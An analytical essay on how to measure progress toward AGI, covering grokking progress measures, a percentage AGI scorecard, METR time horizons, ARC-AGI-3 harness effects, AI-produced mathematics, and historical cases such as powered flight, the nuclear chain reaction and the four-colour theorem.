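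In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues found such measures by working out how a small network did addition modulo 113. In this arithmetic, counting starts again at 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on new pairs. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed and apparently sudden learning "grokking". Someone looking only at the test results would have seen almost no progress for thousands of passes.

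The researchers then took the finished network apart. It had learned to place each number on a circle, as on a clock face, and to add two numbers by adding their rotations. On one circle, several wrong answers can lie close to the right one. The network therefore used five circles at once, with the numbers going round each at a different rate, or frequency. To judge a possible answer *c* to the sum *a* + *b*, it added together terms of the form

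cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*) / 113)

for five values of *k*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. All five cosines reach their maximum when *c* is the right answer, and for other answers they tend to cancel out. When the researchers removed these five frequencies from the network's output, it did no better than chance. When they removed all the others, it did slightly better than before.

The researchers could now go back to saved copies of the network and look for the same method in its early stages, using two measures. Restricted loss is the network's error when it can use only the five frequencies. Excluded loss is its error on the training pairs when it can use everything except those frequencies. If excluded loss rises while ordinary training error stays low, the network is relying less on memorised answers and more on the circles.

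The two measures divided training into three periods. During the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs. From about 1,400 to 9,400, it built the circle method, and both measures changed gradually while the ordinary training and test errors stayed flat. From 9,400 to 14,000, it discarded the memorised answers, because the training procedure penalised large weights and the circle method needed less weight. The test error fell suddenly only in this third period, after the network had already learned the general method.

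This is strong evidence that a flat test score can hide progress. But Nanda and colleagues got the five frequencies from the finished network, so they could not have calculated either measure during the first training run. They acknowledged that their measures fit one small task and could not predict when the jump would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI systems, finds that researchers still usually derive progress measures from a finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier versions. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), experimenters could apply the same kind of measure to a different task because they already knew the correct rule, a checkerboard pattern on a 48-by-48 grid. Researchers cannot derive measures of progress toward AGI from a finished AGI, because none exists.

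### Measures that need less knowledge

More recent work has tried to remove the need to know the method in advance. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) treats a network as two components. The earlier layers turn each input into an internal representation, a long list of numbers, and the last layer reads the answer from that list. The paper's main measure, the critical dimension, shows how well the representation separates inputs with different correct answers. It is the smallest size to which the lists can be randomly compressed such that a flat boundary can still separate the groups at least half the time. A smaller value means a more robust separation. Calculating it requires knowing the correct answers, but not how the network reaches them.

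The critical dimension fell gradually throughout training on modular addition and two other tasks known for grokking. Roughly 20% to 80% of its total fall on the training examples, and 5% to 50% on the test examples, came before the test results jumped, depending on the task and the type of network.

Someone could observe this progress without understanding the solution. But Chou and colleagues calculated the percentages after training, when they knew the total fall. Halfway through a run, an observer would see the number falling without knowing where it would stop. The spread from 5% to 50% is also too wide for anyone to predict how soon the jump will come.

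The same measures showed that a test score can stay flat and then rise even though the network was not building a good solution in the meantime. Earlier researchers had reported grokking in a network that recognised handwritten digits, after starting it with unusually large weights and training it on 1,000 of the 60,000 available examples. Chou and colleagues found that this network's internal representation got worse while its test results were flat. Its final accuracy was around 80%, whereas a much simpler method reaches nearly 98%. The delay disappeared with ordinary training.

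Forecasting the jump has so far required knowing more about what to look for. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small language models with identical settings and watched for induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Induction depends on a simpler component that lets the model look back at the previous word. The time at which this component formed almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models acquired induction (rank correlation 0.977). It typically gave 975 training steps of warning, about 15% of the training run.

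Howe then designed an artificial language in which looking at the previous word was useful even without induction, and prevented the models from learning induction. The component that looks at the previous word formed anyway, and the simple warning rule gave a false alarm in all ten runs. A stricter rule, which also checked for other parts of the mechanism, gave no false alarms. Howe limits the claim to small models and to named abilities whose precursors researchers already know. AGI has no agreed list of precursors, and a component that looks like one might have formed for some other reason, as it did in the artificial language.

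## What measurements of current AI systems show

Without a list of precursors to look for, some researchers have graded AI systems on the abilities that psychologists say make up human intelligence. Others measure the length of the tasks a system can finish, or how well it works out the rules of an unfamiliar game. In 2026 the best systems reached the limit of what two well-known tests could measure. Performance has clearly improved a great deal, but it is harder to tell from these results how many ideas are missing or how much work remains.

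### A percentage score for AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its thinking. To turn this into a number, the paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over about a century by giving people many kinds of mental test and studying which results tend to go together. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, such as reasoning, and many narrower ones. A standard version has sixteen broad abilities, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as touch and smell, and based their own ten abilities on the rest.

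Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 percentage points, divided among narrower skills. The paper describes the tasks but does not set fixed questions. Anyone can try the tasks on a system by hand and award marks, using the best tests available at the time.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
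| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

A third of the 30-point rise came from seeing and hearing, on which GPT-4 had scored zero. Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two scores on their website in August 2026.

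*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), which one of the paper's co-authors helped write, treats the total score as a distance and describes GPT-5 as roughly halfway to AGI. But the percentage measures the share of work done only if every point takes about the same effort to gain, and there are several reasons to doubt that.

Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten abilities equally to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. If long-term memory storage counted for half the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score about 32% instead of 57%. Within the ten abilities, planning is worth 1 point of 100, the same as keeping a musical beat, while a natural-sounding voice is worth 3. A system that could not plan, infer an unstated rule from feedback or understand what other people believe could still score 96%.

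The total also lets strength in one ability make up for a complete lack of another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing new between sessions can count as generally intelligent, however many points it earns elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly warn that a system with a score of 90% but no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia.

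The score behaves this way because it is an ordinary average (arithmetic mean). *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a different kind of measure, and even simple alternatives give very different results. The geometric mean multiplies the ten marks together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. The harmonic mean, which is used to average speeds over equal distances, penalises low marks even more heavily. The table shows how GPT-5's score depends on its mark for memory storage, with the other marks unchanged.

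| Mark for memory storage | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 57% | 39% | 9% |
| 10% | 58% | 49% | 37% |
| 100% | 67% | 61% | 55% |

Raising the memory score from 1% to 10% adds less than a point to the ordinary average, but about 10 points to the geometric mean and 28 to the harmonic mean. The right choice of average depends on how far other abilities can compensate for weak memory, and researchers don't understand how a general intelligence works well enough to know that.

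In current AI systems, some abilities already stand in for others. Users give a model a whole set of documents at the start of a session because it cannot retain them from earlier sessions. They connect it to a search engine because it does not reliably recall facts. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they can mislead people about when AGI will arrive. The workarounds make systems more useful, so they count as progress in performance even if they hide a missing ability.

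The abilities also depend on one another, so one improvement can raise several scores. GPT-5 lost 6 points for visual processing, 3 for visual working memory, and 2 for induction, which Khoja and Hiscott also attribute mainly to poor vision. The leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when they received the puzzles as text instead of pictures. If one advance in vision fixed all three weaknesses, it would add 11 points, a quarter of the points GPT-5 lost, while an equally difficult advance in planning could add at most one.

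Khoja and Hiscott come closer to measuring the remaining work by asking what kind of advance each gap needs instead of using the total. They distinguish between ordinary research and engineering, "standard breakthroughs" about as large as the first reasoning models, and paradigm shifts as large as pretrained transformers. They expect ordinary research and engineering to supply 33 of the 43 missing points. The other 10 are all for long-term memory storage, which they think probably needs one standard breakthrough.

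The evidence for these judgements varies. On one test of spatial reasoning, OpenAI's models rose from 43.8% in May 2024 to 70.8% in August 2025, against a human average of 88.9%, so continued progress seems a reasonable guess. On a test of whether events in a video are physically possible, the best models did only slightly better than chance. Khoja and Hiscott would not be surprised if ordinary engineering solved this too, whereas Yann LeCun has argued that it may take more fundamental advances. These scores don't show who is right. Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030, but he bases these forecasts on his opinion of what closing each gap requires.

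The scorecard still has an advantage over most tests. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares rival definitions of AGI, points out that psychologists had chosen the list of abilities in advance, so developers cannot pass by excelling at whatever their system happens to do well. The paper also finds that the scorecard leaves out autonomous action, does not require a system to cope with unfamiliar conditions, and leaves unclear whether a system may rely on a person to prompt it at each step. The scorecard therefore measures the breadth of a system's performance. A score that stays at zero across generations of models is a hint that an idea may be missing.

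Developers can avoid the problem of weights by reporting a separate score for each ability instead of combining them. Google DeepMind's framework of March 2026 also uses ten mental faculties, but it compares a system with human baselines on each one and reports the results as a profile. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise recommend publishing the profile alongside the total. A profile shows where a system is weak without implying that it is 57% of the way to AGI. It doesn't show how hard the weaknesses are to fix.

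### Time horizons

METR measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. It finds out how long a skilled person needs for each task in a set, mostly software tasks, and records how often a model succeeds. Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. A two-hour horizon means that the model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

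In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR gave GPT-4 a horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 one of 214 minutes, although a later correction reduced the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it could not give a more exact figure. To measure longer horizons, it needs many tasks that take people days or weeks, and data on how long people take to do them.

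Time has one advantage over a percentage as a scale: an hour means the same whatever tests researchers choose. But the scale has no natural end, so measuring the distance to AGI requires deciding what task length would count as AGI. The table starts from 16 hours and assumes that the trend continues. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the recent doubling time at roughly four months, while METR's figure for 2019 to 2025 was about seven months.

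| Task length taken as the goal | Doublings needed | Time at 4 months each | Time at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 1.1 years | 2.0 years |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 2.3 years | 4.1 years |
| A 40-year career (80,000 hours) | 12.3 | 4.1 years | 7.2 years |

Even people who agree about the trend can therefore give dates several years apart because they have different goals in mind. Those who doubt the trend will not accept any of these dates. In Benson-Tilsen's horse example, harnessing more horses could have produced an equally regular series of doublings until adding more stopped helping.

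Tasks of the same length can also require different amounts of agency. Cole Wyeth, who thinks language models are worst at pursuing goals over many actions, noted in 2025 that METR had found rapid growth in many areas besides software. But progress was generally years behind in the areas that demanded the most independent action, and it was much slower in self-driving cars. He suspected that models improve more slowly at tasks that require more agency. If he is right, the software trend is a poor guide to the areas that will hold AGI back longest.

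A rising time horizon is strong evidence of better performance on well-defined tasks. It also matters in practice for the remaining work, since a system that can do a researcher's two-day programming job frees the researcher to do something else. But it provides little direct evidence about missing ideas, because the horizon can rise through a new method, more training or fewer careless mistakes.

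### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can learn something new. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026 as a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, discover the goal and plan how to reach it. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so it scores systems on whether they finish and how many actions they take.

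ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that about 500 members of the public tried the games, and that the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. People can solve every game, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

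When the test came out, the best AI models scored below 1%. François Chollet, who created the ARC series, said at the time that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Within six months, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around it.

Developers call this surrounding software a harness. It sends the state of the game to the model, returns the model's moves and controls how much of earlier turns the model can still see. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra had to rely on the notes it chose to keep. The other harness used features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserved the model's private reasoning between turns and summarised long histories to make room for more.

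OpenAI had already shown in July how much harness settings matter by changing two of them without changing the model, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest moves once the record of the game grew too long.

| Model and games | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
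|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that Sol scored on ARC Prize's own test. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the two scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for a new model.

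The amount of reasoning that the testers allowed also affected Astra's score. In the standard harness, the score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on this setting, and Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. In OpenAI's harness, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. The same trained model therefore scored anywhere from 17.5% to 99.9% on the same test, and people who saw only one of these scores could have reached very different conclusions about AI progress depending on which one they saw.

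The higher score relied on retained reasoning and summaries, which OpenAI had described as features of its ordinary products. A person who forgot every earlier thought after each move would play badly too. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers blamed Astra's record scores on heavy prompt optimisation. ARC Prize now reports both results, because the standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies and the other shows what a model can do with the memory tools its developer intended. The foundation expects a future AGI to manage with the standard harness.

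The gap between the two scores is informative for forecasters. On the 2025 scorecard, GPT-5 scored zero only on long-term memory storage. On ARC-AGI-3, engineers made up for some of the model's forgetfulness with existing software, which supports Demski's view that developers can fix many faults without a deep new idea. But the games are short compared with a job. Hendrycks and colleagues argued that letting a model read more text at once would not replace memory for tasks that last days or weeks, and ARC-AGI-3 does not test that claim.

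In OpenAI's harness, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understood how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games. Astra achieved its efficiency partly by keeping notes in a compact shorthand it invented for each game, recording where objects were, what the controls did and which moves to make next.

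Demski asked in the dialogue whether a test like the earlier ARC puzzles could check Benson-Tilsen's claim that language models do not quickly pick up new analogies or form new concepts. Benson-Tilsen answered with his general objection to benchmarks, that their tasks have to be short, similar to one another and easy to mark. ARC-AGI-3 has all three features. Its games follow fixed rules and have definite goals, and ARC Prize says they do not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

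Chollet, however, had said beforehand what a rapid rise would mean, and ARC Prize had named an ability it expected AI to lack. By the standard proposed earlier for sceptics, those statements support treating Astra's result as real progress in learning from experience. Benson-Tilsen never accepted the test, so he can still conclude that the games needed less general intelligence than their designers thought, but his case would be stronger if he had said so before the result.

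Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went much further than ARC Prize and said he personally thought AGI had been reached, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia announced that it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither named a definition or a test, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted. The society also lists older proposed tests on which nobody had directly evaluated Astra, including a set of ten very different tasks chosen by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would take success on eight as strong evidence of generality. ARC Prize had warned from the start that a perfect score on its games would not prove AGI, and it did not claim that Astra was AGI.

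### Solving problems and inventing concepts

Benson-Tilsen predicted in writing that in "the next few years" language models probably would not invent many interesting mathematical concepts, do insightful science unaided, or match the models of the day with 300 times less data. He set no exact deadline, so none of the three predictions has expired, but by October 2026 the evidence supported some more than others.

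AI has improved very quickly at solving mathematical problems that somebody has already stated. AGI Society reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult problems with answers that a computer can check. OpenAI said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks of points and lines. The conjecture states that if a network would stay in one piece after you removed any single line, it has a set of loops that together use every line exactly twice.

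In September OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a much more famous problem, whether the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids always have smooth solutions. An unreleased model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra then helped put it into a form that a computer could verify. AGI Society stressed that independent mathematicians still had to examine it. The society also warned against crediting one system with the combined abilities of several.

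In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If a Lean proof passes, the conclusion follows from the assumptions as written. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims and judge whether the result is interesting. OpenAI acknowledged that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

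None of this directly contradicts the first prediction, which was about concepts. The history of algebra shows the difference between answering a question and developing a new concept. For centuries mathematicians looked for a formula to solve equations of the fifth degree, like the one for quadratics. In the 1820s Niels Henrik Abel answered the question by proving that no such general formula exists. A few years later Évariste Galois studied the symmetries among the solutions of equations to explain which equations can be solved in this way. His work gave mathematicians the concept of a group, which nobody had asked him to invent and which they went on to use in geometry, physics and chemistry.

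But the two kinds of achievement often occur together, because a hard problem may be out of reach until someone finds the right concept. Demski relied on this in the dialogue. He thought Benson-Tilsen pictured a model getting better at proofs by memorising more of them. Demski expected that beyond some point a model would improve only by inventing new abstractions while it worked on a particular problem. If he is right, some of OpenAI's proofs should contain ideas that mathematicians can use elsewhere. If the proofs are long combinations of known techniques, that would support Benson-Tilsen.

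It may take years to tell whether a concept has become established, because mathematicians first have to read the proof, notice a useful definition in it and apply that definition to their own problems. The absence of widely adopted AI concepts a few days after the manuscripts appeared is therefore almost no evidence for the prediction. The same absence around 2028 would be much better evidence, provided that mathematicians had studied the manuscripts closely by then.

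Another of Benson-Tilsen's claims is harder to test. He said that whatever current AI does can be at most two of three things: interesting (new and useful), superhuman, and general (showing an understanding that truly applies across fields). A correct solution to a famous open problem would be interesting and superhuman, so he could say that it was not general. But he gave no procedure for deciding whether the understanding behind a proof is general, which leaves him open to Demski's "god of the gaps" charge.

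His predictions concern what a system originates, which he distinguishes from novelty. Like the child with the chair, someone can originate an idea that billions of people have had before. On this view, a new theorem might require very little origination, while rediscovering an old concept without having read about it could require a lot. Astra's shorthand for ARC games is a small example that may or may not count as origination. The model made up the notation for itself, but it had learned how people write such notations from a vast amount of existing mathematics and code.

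### Research without help

"Insightful science on its own" is the vaguest of the three predictions. A system might fail because it lacks insight or because it needs help, and scientists disagree about what counts as insight and what counts as help.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering. The original authors judged the results and rejected both. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one test with GPT-5.6 Sol, the outcome was similar.

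Two papers are a very small sample, and both models are older than Astra. The pattern still matches what Benson-Tilsen expects, since the agents could do the work the questions called for but did not produce research that experts would accept. The researchers also supplied the questions, so the agents did not have to find a problem worth studying.

OpenAI's mathematics is the strongest evidence on the other side. Demski wrote in 2025 that he expected the models of 2027 to resemble a smart PhD student about as much as GPT-4 resembled a smart high-school student. He guessed that Benson-Tilsen would expect them to have memorised nearly all the research papers and still be unable to write a new one. If many of the 722 manuscripts are sound, the expectation he attributed to Benson-Tilsen is already wrong, at least for mathematics. But Benson-Tilsen had not quite accepted that description of his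 view, saying that a trained model does have a tiny amount of fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with new problems, as opposed to stored knowledge.

Mathematics may also be an exception. A system can check a formal proof in minutes and try again if it fails, which gives developers plenty of clear results to train on. In most sciences, experiments take longer and can mislead, and scientists need skill to decide which results to believe. Success in mathematics therefore makes success in other fields more likely, but it doesn't show how soon that will come. The second prediction looks weaker than it did in 2025, but it has not clearly failed.

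### Learning from less data

Benson-Tilsen later suggested larger numbers for the third prediction and restated it in terms of the books a well-read person has read by age 40, so it may not be the easiest to score even though it contains a number.

These versions are quite different tests. Suppose a leading model trains on ten trillion words, and a keen reader finishes 50 books a year for 30 years, each 100,000 words long.

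| Version of the prediction | Words the smaller model may use | Reduction in data |
|---|---|---|
| 300 times less | 33 billion | 300 times |
| 1,000 times less | 10 billion | 1,000 times |
| 3,000 times less | 3.3 billion | 3,000 times |
| Ten times a keen reader's books | 1.5 billion | about 6,700 times |

A model that matched the leading models after training on 20 billion words would refute the original prediction but not the others. The predictions also differ in which models it has to match. The original specified the models of the time, a target that gets easier to reach as methods improve. The version with books refers to modern flagship models, and if that means whichever models lead at the time of the test, the target changes as new models take the lead.

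One of Demski's two reasons to expect better use of data was the BabyLM Challenge, whose entrants used far less text than any version of the prediction allows. But they only matched GPT-2, so their results do not show that the same methods would work at a high level of ability.

His other reason was that larger networks generally learn more from the same number of examples. He compared the models of 2025 to a parrot that had read the whole internet, which might do well on textbook questions and badly on new ones because its brain was small. If size is the cause, the weakness should shrink as networks grow, even without new ideas. But a company that trains a larger model usually also gives it more text, so comparing its models doesn't isolate the effect of size. That would require training a very large model on a deliberately small amount of text, which is expensive and has little commercial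 appeal while more text is available.

ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently a model learns during use, while the prediction concerns how much data its earlier training takes. Astra learned each new game from fewer actions than most people needed, which is hard to reconcile with a general claim that language models learn slowly from experience. But it had already had an enormous amount of training before it saw the first game. A model could learn new things very quickly during use and still need thousands of times more text than a person to reach that point.

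For estimating when AGI will arrive, how quickly a model learns during use may matter more than how much initial training it needs, because companies have to train it only once. The amount of initial training matters more for judging whether researchers have found the ideas behind human learning, since people need far less and nobody has shown how they do it.

### Wyeth's condition

Wyeth said he would change his mind if AI systems reached a time horizon of more than 8 to 16 hours on realistic software tasks. He also said that if AI systems acted competently and independently, he would accept short timelines with a probability of at least 75%. He offered to bet money on the question with the team behind *AI 2027*.

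METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview reaches the top of that range, but whether it meets the condition depends on how "realistic" is interpreted. The person who pressed Wyeth for details had suggested messy jobs that take a skilled worker a week and require the AI to go back to whoever requested the work to clear up ambiguities. METR's tasks are tidier, and the longest horizon it can measure reliably is less than half a working week, so someone could reasonably argue that the result doesn't meet the condition.

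His other examples are now somewhat weaker. In 2025 he pointed out that no language model had finished a *Pokémon* game without people adjusting its software along the way, and said this put the models below the level of a child. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has since finished *Pokémon FireRed* using only the picture on the screen. The same model won a randomly generated challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a strategy game released after the model's training data ended.

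Benson-Tilsen had expected such successes and did not see them as strong evidence that AGI was near, but they should carry more weight with Wyeth. Another participant argued in 2025 that it was too early to judge because companies had only recently begun training models to use tools. He expected to get a first reasonable idea of what this training could achieve from the 2026 models, and to learn which of its limits were fundamental from the 2027 models.

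## Past problems whose class of solution was known first

For a solved problem, historians can date when someone named the right class of solution, list what was still missing, and count the years until somebody had a working design. Examples include the aeroplane, the nuclear reactor, the proof of the four-colour theorem and image recognition by neural networks. Cyc, a project to write down human common sense by hand, is a useful contrast because its staff counted their work carefully but never reached the goal.

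### Powered flight

Early inventors of flying machines mostly imitated birds, whose wings provide lift and thrust in the same motion. In 1799 George Cayley engraved a design on a silver disc that separated the two functions. It had a fixed wing for lift, another device to push the machine forward, and a tail to steer it. He published the principles in 1809 and 1810, and nearly every aeroplane since has belonged to the class he described.

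Cayley lacked a light engine, reliable figures for the lift of different wings, and a way to keep a machine level in gusty air. Drawings of aircraft looked quite modern long before anyone had all three. According to *The Wright Brothers*, Wilbur Wright paid tribute in 1909 to John Stringfellow, a pioneer of the 1840s whose design had two propellers and both vertical and horizontal steering.

Wilbur and Orville Wright began their experiments in 1899. *The Secret of Flight* (Warren, 2023) recounts that they were bicycle mechanics with no training in engineering and paid for everything themselves. They thought control was the main unsolved problem, and they tried to solve it by twisting the wings so that one side lifted more than the other. But their 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift that published tables predicted, and it sometimes turned the wrong way. According to Aviation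 Quotations, Wilbur recalled seven years later, in a speech in Paris on 5 November 1908, that he had told Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright* gives the remark in slightly different words.

That autumn the brothers built a small wind tunnel, a wooden box with a fan at one end, and tested about 200 model wings in a couple of months. Their 1902 glider used the results and had a movable rudder, and they flew it hundreds of times under control. They now had a complete design and needed only an engine. They calculated that about eight horsepower would be enough, and their mechanic built an engine that gave about twelve. On 17 December 1903 they made four flights, the longest lasting 59 seconds. American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe to Fly* dates the first practical aeroplane to October 1905, when their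 third machine could turn, circle and stay up for half an hour.

Others could have measured progress by lift, by the length of glides or by engine power. Engine power would have been a misleading measure. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had a 52-horsepower engine that weighed about four pounds per horsepower, while the Wrights' engine weighed about fifteen pounds per horsepower. Yet Langley's aircraft fell into the Potomac River on 8 December 1903, nine days before the Wrights flew. The class of solution had been known for 104 years by then, and the Wrights had needed less than five years to develop an aircraft that worked.

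### The nuclear chain reaction

In September 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard was crossing a London street when he thought of a way to release the energy in atoms. He had read a report in which Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed the idea of useful power from atoms. According to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history, Szilard realised that if an element gave off more than one neutron for each one it absorbed, those neutrons could release still more and keep the reaction going.

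Szilard did not know which element would do this. He wrongly suspected beryllium, and the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* article adds that he had no idea what experiments would find the right material. But he had worked out much of what would follow from finding it. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the patent application he filed on 4 July 1934 described critical mass, the amount of material needed to keep too many neutrons from escaping through the surface.

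The class was small, because chemists knew of only about 90 elements. Szilard later recalled that he had considered testing them one by one, but found the prospect boring and hoped to raise money to hire someone else. Few people were interested in paying. In Rome in 1934, Enrico Fermi split uranium atoms by bombarding them with neutrons, but he believed he had made new, heavier elements. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in December 1938. That same week, Szilard wrote to the British Admiralty, which held his secret patent, that there was no longer much need to maintain it.

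Fermi was doubtful even after the discovery of fission. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book warning about superintelligence, retells the story. The physicist Isidor Rabi asked Fermi about a chain reaction, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Rabi pressed him, Fermi said he meant it was a remote possibility, and then put the chance at 10%. This was early in 1939, when nobody knew whether splitting uranium released enough spare neutrons. Within weeks, two teams at Columbia University, one including Fermi, had measured about two neutrons for each atom split. Fermi is a poor example of a stubborn expert, because 10% was a reasonable guess about a question that a quick experiment was about to settle.

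From then on physicists had an exact measure of how close they were. Let *k* be the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If *k* is below 1, one starting neutron produces a total of

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *k*)

neutrons before the reaction dies out. That is about 8 when *k* is 0.87 and 100 when *k* is 0.99. At 1 the sum has no limit and the reaction sustains itself. Henry Smyth's official history of 1945 reports that a stack of graphite and uranium at Columbia reached 0.87 in 1941. With purer materials and a better layout, the figure passed 1 in the summer of 1942. While the team was building the full reactor in Chicago, it plotted the neutron readings after each few layers and could predict which layer would be enough. Lanouette, in *Ideas by Szilard, physics by Fermi*, dates the first self-sustaining reaction to 2 December 1942.

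The whole process took nine years, five of them before the discovery of fission. Szilard could define success in 1933, but he could not tell whether he was five years or fifty from finding the right element. After 1939 the work was still large and expensive, but the people doing it could see how much was left.

### The four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough for any flat map on which neighbouring countries must differ in colour. Francis Guthrie raised the question in 1852. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that turned out to be wrong, but it used the same class of argument as the proof that eventually worked.

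Kempe assumed that some map needs five colours and tried to show that the smallest such map cannot exist. He used an unavoidable set of arrangements of countries, meaning that every map contains at least one of them. He then tried to show that each arrangement is reducible, meaning that any map containing it can be coloured with four colours if a certain smaller map can. A reducible arrangement cannot appear in the smallest map that needs five colours, so if every arrangement in an unavoidable set is reducible, no such map exists.

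Kempe's set contained four arrangements: a country with two, three, four or five neighbours. A counting rule shows that they are unavoidable. If exactly three countries meet at every corner and *C*ₖ is the number of countries with *k* neighbours, then

4*C*₂ + 3*C*₃ + 2*C*₄ + *C*₅ − *C*₇ − 2*C*₈ − 3*C*₉ − … = 12.

Because the total is positive, at least one of the first four terms must be positive. Kempe correctly proved that a country with two, three or four neighbours is reducible, but in 1890 Percy Heawood found the mistake in Kempe's argument for five neighbours. Counted by cases, the proof was three quarters finished, but the remaining case took another 86 years.

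Mathematicians had to replace the country with five neighbours by larger arrangements that they could prove reducible. The German mathematician Heinrich Heesch developed a method for finding candidates. Each country with *k* neighbours gets a charge of 6 − *k*. The counting rule fixes the total at 12, and moving charge between countries cannot change it, so some country always ends up positive. A researcher chooses rules for moving the charge and lists every arrangement in which a country can still be positive afterwards. That list is an unavoidable set. In a simple example, a fifth of a unit moves from each country with five neighbours to every neighbour that has seven or more. A country can then end up positive only if a five-neighbour country touches another one or touches a country with six neighbours. Neither pair is reducible, so the researcher has to try better rules.

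Heesch described the plan in lectures in 1948. Robin Wilson, who has written a history of the problem, reports that the young Wolfgang Haken was in the audience and remembered hearing that there might be ten thousand cases and that Heesch had checked five hundred, at about one a day. At that rate, the rest would have taken 26 years, until 1974. That date is close to the true one only by luck, because the final proof used fewer cases and a very different method of checking.

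None of the obvious measures of progress worked well. One was the size of map for which people had proved the theorem, which rose from 25 countries in 1922 to 35 by mid-century and 40 in 1968. That growth did not indicate that a proof for maps of every size was eight years away. Another measure was the number of reducible arrangements found. Heesch eventually listed 2,669, compared with 1,482 in the published proof, but his list was not an unavoidable set.

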